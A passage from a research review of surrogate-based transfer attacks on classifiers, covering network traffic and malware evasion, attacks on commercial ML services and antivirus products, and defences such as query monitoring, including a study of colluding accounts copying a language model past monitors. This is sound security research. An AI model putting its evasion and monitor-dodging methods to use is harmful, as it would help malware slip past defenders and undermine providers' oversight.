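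The control is also less strict than it looks. Nassiri and colleagues drew each feature's noise uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$, so its root-mean-square size was $\varepsilon/\sqrt3$, or about $0.58\varepsilon$. PGD tends to move features by the full $\varepsilon$. If it did so for most features, its changes were about 1.7 times as long as the noise, and some of its lead came from this extra length. A fairer control would move every feature by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down at random.

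*NetGuise* gives the clearest comparison between a trained attack and random noise, and its attack made only changes that real traffic allows. Random padding and delay made a classifier assign a wrong label chosen by the attacker to 3 to 5 per cent of flows, compared with 82 to 86 per cent for the trained generator. When any wrong label counted as a success, the rates were 11 to 15 per cent for random changes and 90 to 93 per cent for the generator. The two methods added similar amounts of padding, but the generator added more delay.

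### A 74 per cent accurate surrogate for Windows malware

The November 2026 malware study by Alevcan and colleagues seems to support the claim that a surrogate needn't be accurate. Using a surrogate with 73.97 per cent accuracy, FGSM fooled a random forest with 88.20 per cent accuracy up to 52.9 per cent of the time. But they tested only one surrogate, so it's unclear whether a more accurate one would have done better.

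The 52.9 per cent also includes the forest's ordinary mistakes. Alevcan and colleagues count every altered program that the forest misclassifies, and the forest already misclassified 11.8 per cent of unaltered ones. Their results table lists a success rate of zero for unaltered programs, but their own formula gives 11.8 per cent. FGSM at its best raised the misclassification rate by 41.1 points, and PGD raised it by 33.4. At the smallest budget, FGSM's reported 18.9 per cent was a rise of only 7.1 points. Subtracting the ordinary mistakes doesn't change the ranking of the two attacks, since the same mistakes count towards both.

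FGSM's lead over PGD is partly due to its larger changes. At a budget of 0.10, PGD's changes were 0.782 times as long as FGSM's, so PGD should be compared with FGSM at a budget of about 0.078. Interpolating between the reported results gives FGSM a success rate of 39.7 per cent at that smaller budget, down from 45.4 per cent at 0.10, while PGD's rate is 36.2 per cent. The same adjustment at the seven budgets that allow it cuts FGSM's average lead from 6.3 percentage points to about 3.3. Size therefore accounts for roughly half of the lead, and overfitting can explain at most the other half.

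The experiment had no random-noise control, which matters especially for a forest. In the digit experiments of Demontis and colleagues, small changes fooled forests even when they came from poor surrogates. With 30 features, all changeable, random noise might have accounted for much of the success.

The features included file size, the number of imported functions, a timestamp and several yes-or-no flags, plus one padding feature with no content. The attack treated them all as continuous, so it could change a flag by a fraction of a standard deviation. Alevcan and colleagues did not turn the altered features back into working programs, and describe their results as an upper bound.

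### Two equally accurate surrogates with different results

The October 2026 evidence from *NetGuise* weakens the case for simple surrogates. The study trained its generator on one of two surrogates, FastFlow or UniNet, both of which classify a connection from its first 30 packets. FastFlow is a recurrent network that reads the packets in order. UniNet is a larger-capacity model built on the Transformer, which compares all the packets with one another. Their average accuracy was almost the same, at 96.35 per cent for FastFlow and 96.50 per cent for UniNet.

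On video traffic, disguises trained on UniNet had a success rate of 84.2 per cent against GGFAST, a third kind of classifier, compared with 72.6 per cent for those trained on FastFlow. The study reports a similar pattern on mobile and VPN traffic, and concludes that disguises trained on the higher-capacity surrogate transfer better. Its explanation is that disguises trained on FastFlow disrupt only short-range patterns, while other classifiers also use relations between distant packets.

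The UniNet surrogate was not always better. Against separately trained FastFlow victims, it was ahead of the FastFlow surrogate on video traffic (86.8 per cent to 81.8), behind on mobile traffic (83.6 to 85.6) and level on VPN traffic (83.2). This was still a good result for UniNet, because the FastFlow surrogate had the benefit of sharing its victims' architecture. But a shared architecture didn't always help. On video and VPN traffic, disguises trained on UniNet did worse against other UniNet models than against any other kind of victim.

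These results don't support choosing a surrogate by accuracy either, since the two surrogates were almost equally accurate but one was more than 11 points better against GGFAST. Unlike most of the other studies, *NetGuise* trains one generator on many flows instead of computing a separate gradient attack for each input. Training on many flows may average out some of the noise in a complex surrogate's gradient.

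In all these tests, the generator received all 30 packets before altering the first one. When it had to alter each packet before receiving the next, average success fell from 82.0 to 33.2 per cent on VPN traffic and from 81.8 to 5.6 per cent on mobile traffic. This effect was far larger than that of the choice of surrogate.

### When a drift detector backs up the classifier

Malware changes over time, so some systems add a drift detector, which finds programs unlike those in the training data and passes them to a human analyst. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies an attacker who has to get past both the classifier and the detector. The attacker knows a tenth of the victim's initial training data and computes a single change to apply to every malicious program.

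Yang and colleagues compared three surrogates: a small neural classifier like the victim's and two contrastive autoencoders of different sizes. The autoencoders compress each program into a short list of numbers so that programs of the same class lie close together. The attack on an autoencoder moves malware towards the average legitimate program in this compressed space.

Tests against the malware classifier alone showed little difference between the surrogates. On BODMAS, a dataset of Windows programs, the neural surrogate and the two autoencoders got 97.6, 97.4 and 92.5 per cent of the malware past the classifier with a mid-sized budget. On AndroZoo, a collection of Android apps, the rates were 98.3, 95.0 and 95.3 per cent when the attacker could add up to 200 features.

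The differences between the surrogates showed more clearly against the detectors. The CADE detector maps each program into a compressed space and measures its distance from the centre of each class. When the attack had already changed a program a lot, changing it further could reduce the attack's combined success against the classifier and detector, because the program began to look unlike anything in the training data. Success fell faster with the neural surrogate, whose loss rewards confident classification as legitimate and ignores distance from the centre.

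Transcendent, the other detector, measures how far a program lies from a linear boundary between the classes. It rates a program far beyond the boundary as typical, although CADE may rate the same program as unusual. The neural surrogate could therefore do better than the autoencoder surrogates when the changes were large and Transcendent used an autoencoder's compressed space. When Transcendent used the victim classifier's internal features instead, the attack succeeded much more often on BODMAS, and the two autoencoder surrogates differed less from each other.

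Poisoning produced a similar conflict between fooling the classifier and avoiding the detector. On BODMAS, when the smaller autoencoder supplied the poison, raising the number of poisoned samples from 100 to 1,000 improved the attack on the classifier from 87.1 to 91.3 per cent. But it also doubled the altered malware's distance from the centre of the legitimate samples in one of the detector's models, which made the malware easier to catch. A surrogate that is informative about the classifier can therefore be a poor guide to the classifier and detector together.

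### How many features the attacker can change

Several of these experiments use far fewer features than the term "high-dimensional data" usually suggests. The table shows how many features the victim model receives and how many the attack could change.

| Study and data | Features | Changeable features |
|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues, PDF files | about 100 | about 100, increases only |
| *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, five datasets | 25 to 83 | 14 to 27 |
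| Nassiri and colleagues, CIC-IDS2017 | 75 | 75 |
| Nassiri and colleagues, N-BaIoT | 114 | 114 |
| Alevcan and colleagues, Windows programs | 30 | 30 |
| *NetGuise*, first 30 packets | 90 | 60, increases only |
| Yang and colleagues, BODMAS | 2,381 | 17, increases only |
| Yang and colleagues, AndroZoo | 16,978 | up to 500, additions only |

The BODMAS malware dataset has 2,381 features, but an attacker can change only 17 of them if the program must keep working. By comparison, all 784 features of the handwritten digits and all 3,072 of the small colour photographs could be changed. The total number of features may therefore be a poor guide to how many an attacker can change.

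One of the main arguments for imperfect surrogates is weaker when there are few features. In a linear model with $n$ equally important features, correct signs have $\sqrt n$ times the effect of random ones. This factor is 28 for the digits, about 11 for N-BaIoT and less than 4 for a traffic dataset with 14 changeable features. If a surrogate gets 60 per cent of the signs right, its expected effect exceeds the random fluctuation only when $n$ is above 25, so with 14 features it would do little better than random signs.

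An attacker also has less need for a surrogate when few features can be changed and the victim returns probabilities. The traffic study estimated slopes on its XGBoost surrogate by finite differences, which takes one evaluation of the original input and one for each changeable feature. With 14 such features, an attacker could estimate the victim's own slopes in 15 queries, although a tree-based victim would often return the same score after small changes to a feature.

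## Tests on commercial services and the defences against them

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers ran the victim on their own machines. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues also attacked three victims hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They uploaded the training images, but each company's software chose and trained the model. After that, they could only send the model inputs and read its answers.

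### MetaMind

MetaMind offered a service that trained neural networks automatically. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits, and 36 hours later they had a classifier that was 94.97 per cent accurate and returned only labels.

The researchers trained two surrogates with the same layers, using six rounds of Jacobian-based augmentation, which doubles the set of queries each round. One surrogate started from 150 images in the dataset's test set. The other started from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad, to check that success did not depend on a resemblance between the dataset's training and test images. They then attacked with FGSM at $\varepsilon=0.3$.

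| Starting images | Queries | Surrogate's accuracy | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 test images | 9,600 | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 hand-drawn digits | 6,400 | 67.00% | 78.72% |

The second surrogate was 14 points less accurate, but its transfer rate was only 5.5 points lower. It lost about 0.4 points of transfer for each point of accuracy, compared with about two points in the laboratory test of nine architectures. Both surrogates had the same architecture, so the result fits the idea that differences in architecture caused much of the correlation between accuracy and transfer in the laboratory test. But two surrogates, each trained once, can't establish this, and the two tests also used different budgets.

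MetaMind's model seems to have been unusually easy to fool. The laboratory victim that had exactly the same layers as its surrogate misclassified only 75.74 per cent of images, even with a larger budget of 0.4. As the budget grew, MetaMind's model labelled more of the images as 4s or 8s, whatever digit they showed. Some of its errors may therefore be due to general damage to the images rather than a well-chosen direction of change. The transfer rates also include the roughly 5 per cent of images that the model would have misclassified anyway.

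### Amazon and Google

For the other two services, Papernot and colleagues trained neural and logistic-regression surrogates, starting from 100 images. Amazon's model was 92.17 per cent accurate and Google's 92 per cent. Amazon also returned confidence values, which the researchers ignored. The table shows the share of 10,000 altered images that each service misclassified, again with FGSM at $\varepsilon=0.3$.

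| Queries | Amazon, neural surrogate | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural surrogate | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, alternating step and sampled queries | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

The logistic regression surrogate did better on both services with 800 queries. With 6,400, the neural surrogate matched it on Amazon's model and surpassed it on Google's. In the laboratory, logistic regression stopped improving after three or four rounds of queries while the neural surrogate continued to learn, so the neural surrogate may have done worse at 800 queries only because it needed more training. However, logistic regression did better again on Google's model with the 2,000 selected queries, which suggests that results vary too much between training runs to rank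 the two surrogates from single runs.

Papernot and colleagues later found a page in Amazon's documentation that described its model as multinomial logistic regression, which handles more than two classes. The logistic-regression surrogate was therefore the same type of model as its victim, which makes this a weaker test of transfer. The 96 per cent is also unsurprising, since attacks between separately trained logistic regressions had succeeded more than 94 per cent of the time in the laboratory with the same budget. Google had not disclosed its technique, so its model was a fairer test, though the researchers suspected that it was also simple. They do not report the accuracy of any of these surrogates, so the table cannot show whether accuracy matters.

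The researchers set up all three victims on their own accounts and informed the companies of the results. The tests show that an attacker can train a useful surrogate for a remote model from a few hundred labels, but not that the method defeats a working security product, which would extract its own features from whole files or messages instead of receiving a fixed list of pixel values.

### High agreement with antivirus products

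In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained surrogates for eleven antivirus products, which returned only a verdict of malicious or benign. Two existing surrogate designs, trained on these verdicts alone, agreed with the products on about 94.5 per cent of files on average. A new design, which also learned which parts of a file the verdict depended on, agreed on 97.4 per cent.

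Accuracy would have been a poor measure of how closely these surrogates matched the products they copied. One product labelled only 66 per cent of the files correctly, and the new surrogate for it was also 66 per cent accurate, but the two agreed on 98 per cent of the files.

But Yang, Wang and colleagues argue that a surrogate can agree closely with a product without having recovered the fine detail of its boundary. For 93 per cent of the malicious files they examined, which were up to a megabyte in size, the verdict depended on fewer than 20 bytes. A surrogate that has learned the general appearance of malware can match the product on nearly every ordinary file, even if it has not learned which bytes the product checks. A change to a file may then alter the surrogate's verdict but not the product's, or the reverse. This is a practical version of the earlier split-feature example.

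The best evidence for the argument comes from a comparison of three attacks that used the same new surrogate. Two general-purpose methods of altering files, guided only by the surrogate's verdicts, got 9 and 21 per cent of malicious files past the products. Changing the regions that the surrogate had marked as decisive got 84 per cent through. The surrogate's agreement with the products was identical in all three cases, so it could not have predicted the difference. However, the methods also altered the files in different ways, so knowing where to make changes doesn't explain the whole gap. The study tested only how the products scan files at rest, and a product that also monitors running programs might still catch some of the files that got through.

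### Why hiding the victim's gradient fails

Some defences make the victim's gradient useless to an attacker, which Papernot and colleagues call gradient masking. This can stop a white-box attack, but an attack computed on a surrogate does not use the victim's gradient.

The toy mail filter shows how little such a defence may change. Multiplying its weights and constant by 40 raises the example message's score from 0.5 to 20. The spam probability is then so close to 1 that single-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The computed loss gradient, $(p-y)w$, is therefore zero, and FGSM leaves the message unaltered. Yet the filter labels every possible message as before, so an attacker who trains a surrogate on those labels gets the same surrogate and finds the same change of 0.2 per feature. That change lowers the score from 20 to $-12$ and puts the message in the inbox. The message's distance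 to the boundary is also unchanged, because it equals the score divided by the length of the score's gradient, and the factor of 40 cancels.

Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network on the softened probabilities of another network. This greatly reduces the gradients near the training examples. Adversarial examples computed with FGSM on the defended network rarely fooled it, but those computed on an ordinary surrogate succeeded at all three strengths of the defence tested.

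They also tested adversarial training on a digit classifier in their laboratory. The table compares FGSM attacks computed from the victim's own gradient with FGSM attacks computed from a surrogate's.

| Change per pixel in training | Change per pixel in the attack | Success with the victim's gradient | Success with the surrogate's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
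| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

In the first two rows, the black-box attack did much better than the white-box one. This could not happen under the linear formula, because a transferred change can have at most the full white-box effect. The victim's gradient must have poorly predicted how its score changed over longer distances. Defenders can make the same comparison. If a transferred attack beats the white-box version of the same attack, the defence has probably hidden the gradient without moving the boundary far enough away.

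Training against changes of 0.3 had a larger effect, and almost no attacks of that size from either source succeeded. Papernot and colleagues concluded that defenders should protect against changes of a realistic size instead of very small ones. But all these attacks took a single step, so the success rates near 1 per cent don't show that the victim would also resist PGD.

### Returning less output

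A service can return only labels instead of probabilities. For a simple victim, this removes a great deal of information. If a logistic regression returns an exact probability $p$, the attacker can calculate

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w\cdot x+b$$

so each answer is a linear equation in the unknown weights. With $n$ features, $n+1$ suitably varied queries are enough to find all of them, which for the toy filter means four. A label reveals only the side of the boundary on which the input lies. The cost falls on legitimate users, who can no longer rank results by confidence or choose their own threshold.

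Hiding the probabilities did not protect Amazon's model, because the attack used only the predicted labels. The model received 784 pixel values. If it used them directly and returned exact probabilities, 785 queries would have been enough to copy it. The attack reached a success rate of 96 per cent with only 800 labels. It could succeed without a full copy because it was allowed to make large changes to each image, so the surrogate only had to show roughly how to change the pixels.

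Training the surrogate on scores may help more against more complicated victims. In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) used surrogates trained on the victim's raw scores to attack networks whose defences obscure the gradient. One defence set a random half of the pixels to zero for each input. With changes capped at 0.25 per pixel, the attack fooled this victim on 94 of 100 images, compared with 47 per cent for a surrogate trained on labels alone. Another defence converted each pixel value into a row of bits, much as the weightless networks do. The score-based attack fooled it on all 100 images with changes of average length 2.79, while the label-only attack succeeded 7 per cent of the time with changes of length 3.40.

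These comparisons exaggerate the value of hiding scores, because the attack that used scores had other advantages. It tested its changes on the victim as it went along, and Hashemi and colleagues trained its surrogates on many noisy copies of the images they later attacked. The label-only attack took one FGSM step from a surrogate that started with 150 images. In a separate test, noisy training copies alone cut the average length of a successful change from 3.10 to 1.57, compared with 1.25 for a white-box attack. If the victim were linear, these lengths would correspond to cosines of about 0.4 without the noise and 0.8 with it. How the attacker samples the area around an input can therefore matter as well as what the victim returns.

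A service can falsify probabilities instead of withholding them. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) divides such defences into those that preserve the victim's accuracy and those that sacrifice some of it. A defence that never changes the top label has no effect on an attacker who uses only labels, but one that changes labels has to avoid giving wrong answers to honest users. *T2S* (2026) notes that these defences usually depend on recognising malicious queries, which is difficult in practice.

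*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) surveys defences that change the victim's training or outputs to reduce the accuracy or fidelity of a copied model. Many of these defences target the wrong quantity for preventing evasion, because an inaccurate copy can still help an attacker, as the surrogate for MetaMind did with 67 per cent accuracy. Researchers should therefore also report how often attacks computed on the degraded copy succeed against the victim.

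Query limits, which *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists among the preventive defences, have a similar weakness. A limit low enough to prevent 800 queries would also exclude many ordinary customers, and an attacker could spread the queries over several accounts.

### Watching for suspicious sequences of queries

Some attacks use no surrogate and instead query the victim thousands of times with slightly different versions of one input. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes that the service keep a history of each account's queries and look for such sequences. A neural network converts each image into a short list of numbers, so that a slightly rotated or brightened copy still counts as similar. For every new image, the detector finds the 50 most similar images in the account's history and calculates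 the average distance to them. If the average falls below a threshold, the service closes the account.

Chen and colleagues set their detector's threshold to flag 0.1 per cent of ordinary training images. The most successful attack they designed to evade it still triggered it an average of 97 times per adversarial example, so an attacker would need about that many accounts. They also tried a surrogate trained on queries scattered around a single image. It triggered 82 detections but succeeded only 14 per cent of the time.

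Newer detectors respond much sooner and try to avoid false alarms from harmless sequences, such as stills from a security camera. The detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) collects similar queries, then checks whether the victim's scores on them are correlated over time. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift steadily, whereas those for camera stills should not. The table gives averages over five attacks for this detector and for Blacklight, an earlier one that relies on similarity alone.

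| Images | Detector | Attack queries flagged | Ordinary queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Blacklight, default settings | 91% | 42% |
| ImageNet | Lee and colleagues | 100% | 6% |

The new detector identified attacks after about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. A false-alarm rate of 6 per cent on ordinary queries would still be far too high for a busy service. The test was deliberately hard, though, because more than a quarter of the ordinary images were camera stills.

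Lee and colleagues tested only attacks that search by querying the victim. Chen and colleagues state that their approach "by definition can not detect zero-query attacks". An attacker who trains a surrogate on separate data with the true labels, as Demontis and colleagues did, sends the victim nothing until the altered input is ready, so the detector has no earlier queries to compare it with. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) therefore treats transfer attacks as a separate problem that needs its own defence.

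Queries made to train a surrogate are visible to the victim in principle but harder to recognise as an attack. After three rounds of augmentation, each of Papernot's 100 starting images had produced only seven altered versions. Most of the 50 nearest neighbours of any query would therefore be versions of other images, and a detector like Chen and colleagues' would probably miss the pattern. If the attacker uses unrelated natural inputs, the queries need not be similar at all. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) adds that query detectors have access only to the queries, not to the surrogate or its training.

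Using several accounts makes detection harder still. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, October 2026) tested whether a provider could spot 50 accounts jointly copying a language model's skills amid real chat traffic. Each account sent no more queries than a typical user. Monitors that judged one account at a time caught almost none of these campaigns. Monitors that looked for groups of accounts with unusual topics in common caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 per cent. When natural prompts made up half of each campaign, the best monitor caught the campaign in 50 to 96 per cent of weeks, and two others never did.

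Khilar considers this kind of monitoring only a partial defence. The colluding accounts made up 14 to 50 per cent of those monitored, and he found no usable detector when their share was 2.5 per cent or less. The monitor also flagged customers who were merely running a standard test from several accounts. Detection fell sharply when a campaign grew slowly enough to become part of the history that the monitor used to define normal traffic.

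Training a surrogate for a classifier could require far less traffic than Khilar's campaigns, which sent about 1,640 queries a week. An attacker who spread 800 queries over 50 accounts would send only 16 from each. In Khilar's tests, the campaigns that escaped every detector improved the copied model's mathematics at most 42 per cent as much as an easily detected campaign did. Avoiding detection might reduce effectiveness less in evasion attacks, where the surrogate doesn't have to perform the task well.

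### Smoother victims and training on surrogate-made examples

A defence against an attacker who never queries has to change the victim. Strong regularisation can do this, but it also makes the victim easier to imitate, so the defender gains only if the victim's sensitivity falls by more than its alignment with the surrogate rises. Papernot and colleagues suggest the opposite approach, using more input features or a more complex model, because both increased the number of queries needed to train a surrogate. But extra features can also help the attacker, and an attacker with suitable data doesn't need the queries.

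Another defence is to train the victim model on adversarial examples computed on other models. Papernot and colleagues tested a simple version on Google's service by adding their altered images to the training set and having the service train a new model. Its accuracy was 91.25 per cent, slightly lower than before. They then trained a new neural surrogate on the new model's labels. Its attacks succeeded 94.2 per cent of the time after three rounds and 100 per cent after six, both higher rates than against the original model. Papernot and colleagues suspect that the service used a model too simple to learn resistance. The defence also relied on the attacker continuing to use the old surrogate.

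Ensemble adversarial training is a more thorough version of the same idea. It trains the victim on attacks computed against several fixed networks with different architectures, so that the victim does not adapt to the weaknesses of just one surrogate. Chen and colleagues used it to train a CIFAR-10 network against changes of up to 0.05 per colour value. They then attacked the network through a surrogate that had not been used in this training but had the same training images as the victim. The defended network resisted these attacks noticeably better than an undefended one, but it was noticeably less accurate on unaltered images.

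The protection applies to changes of roughly the size and kind used in training. The digit classifier trained against changes of 0.3, for example, was noticeably easier to fool with changes of 0.4. An attacker who knows about the defence can also choose a defended surrogate, although in the earlier analysis of disclosure, attackers gained at most about one percentage point from knowing.

Ensemble adversarial training does not stop attacks that search by querying the victim, so Chen and colleagues combined it with their detector, which still recognised those attacks on the defended network. An attacker could still evade both defences by training a surrogate on few or dissimilar queries and then sending one input altered more than the examples used in adversarial training. A person might notice such a large change in an image, but it may be no obstacle in malware or network traffic, where content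 can be added without affecting what the file or connection does.
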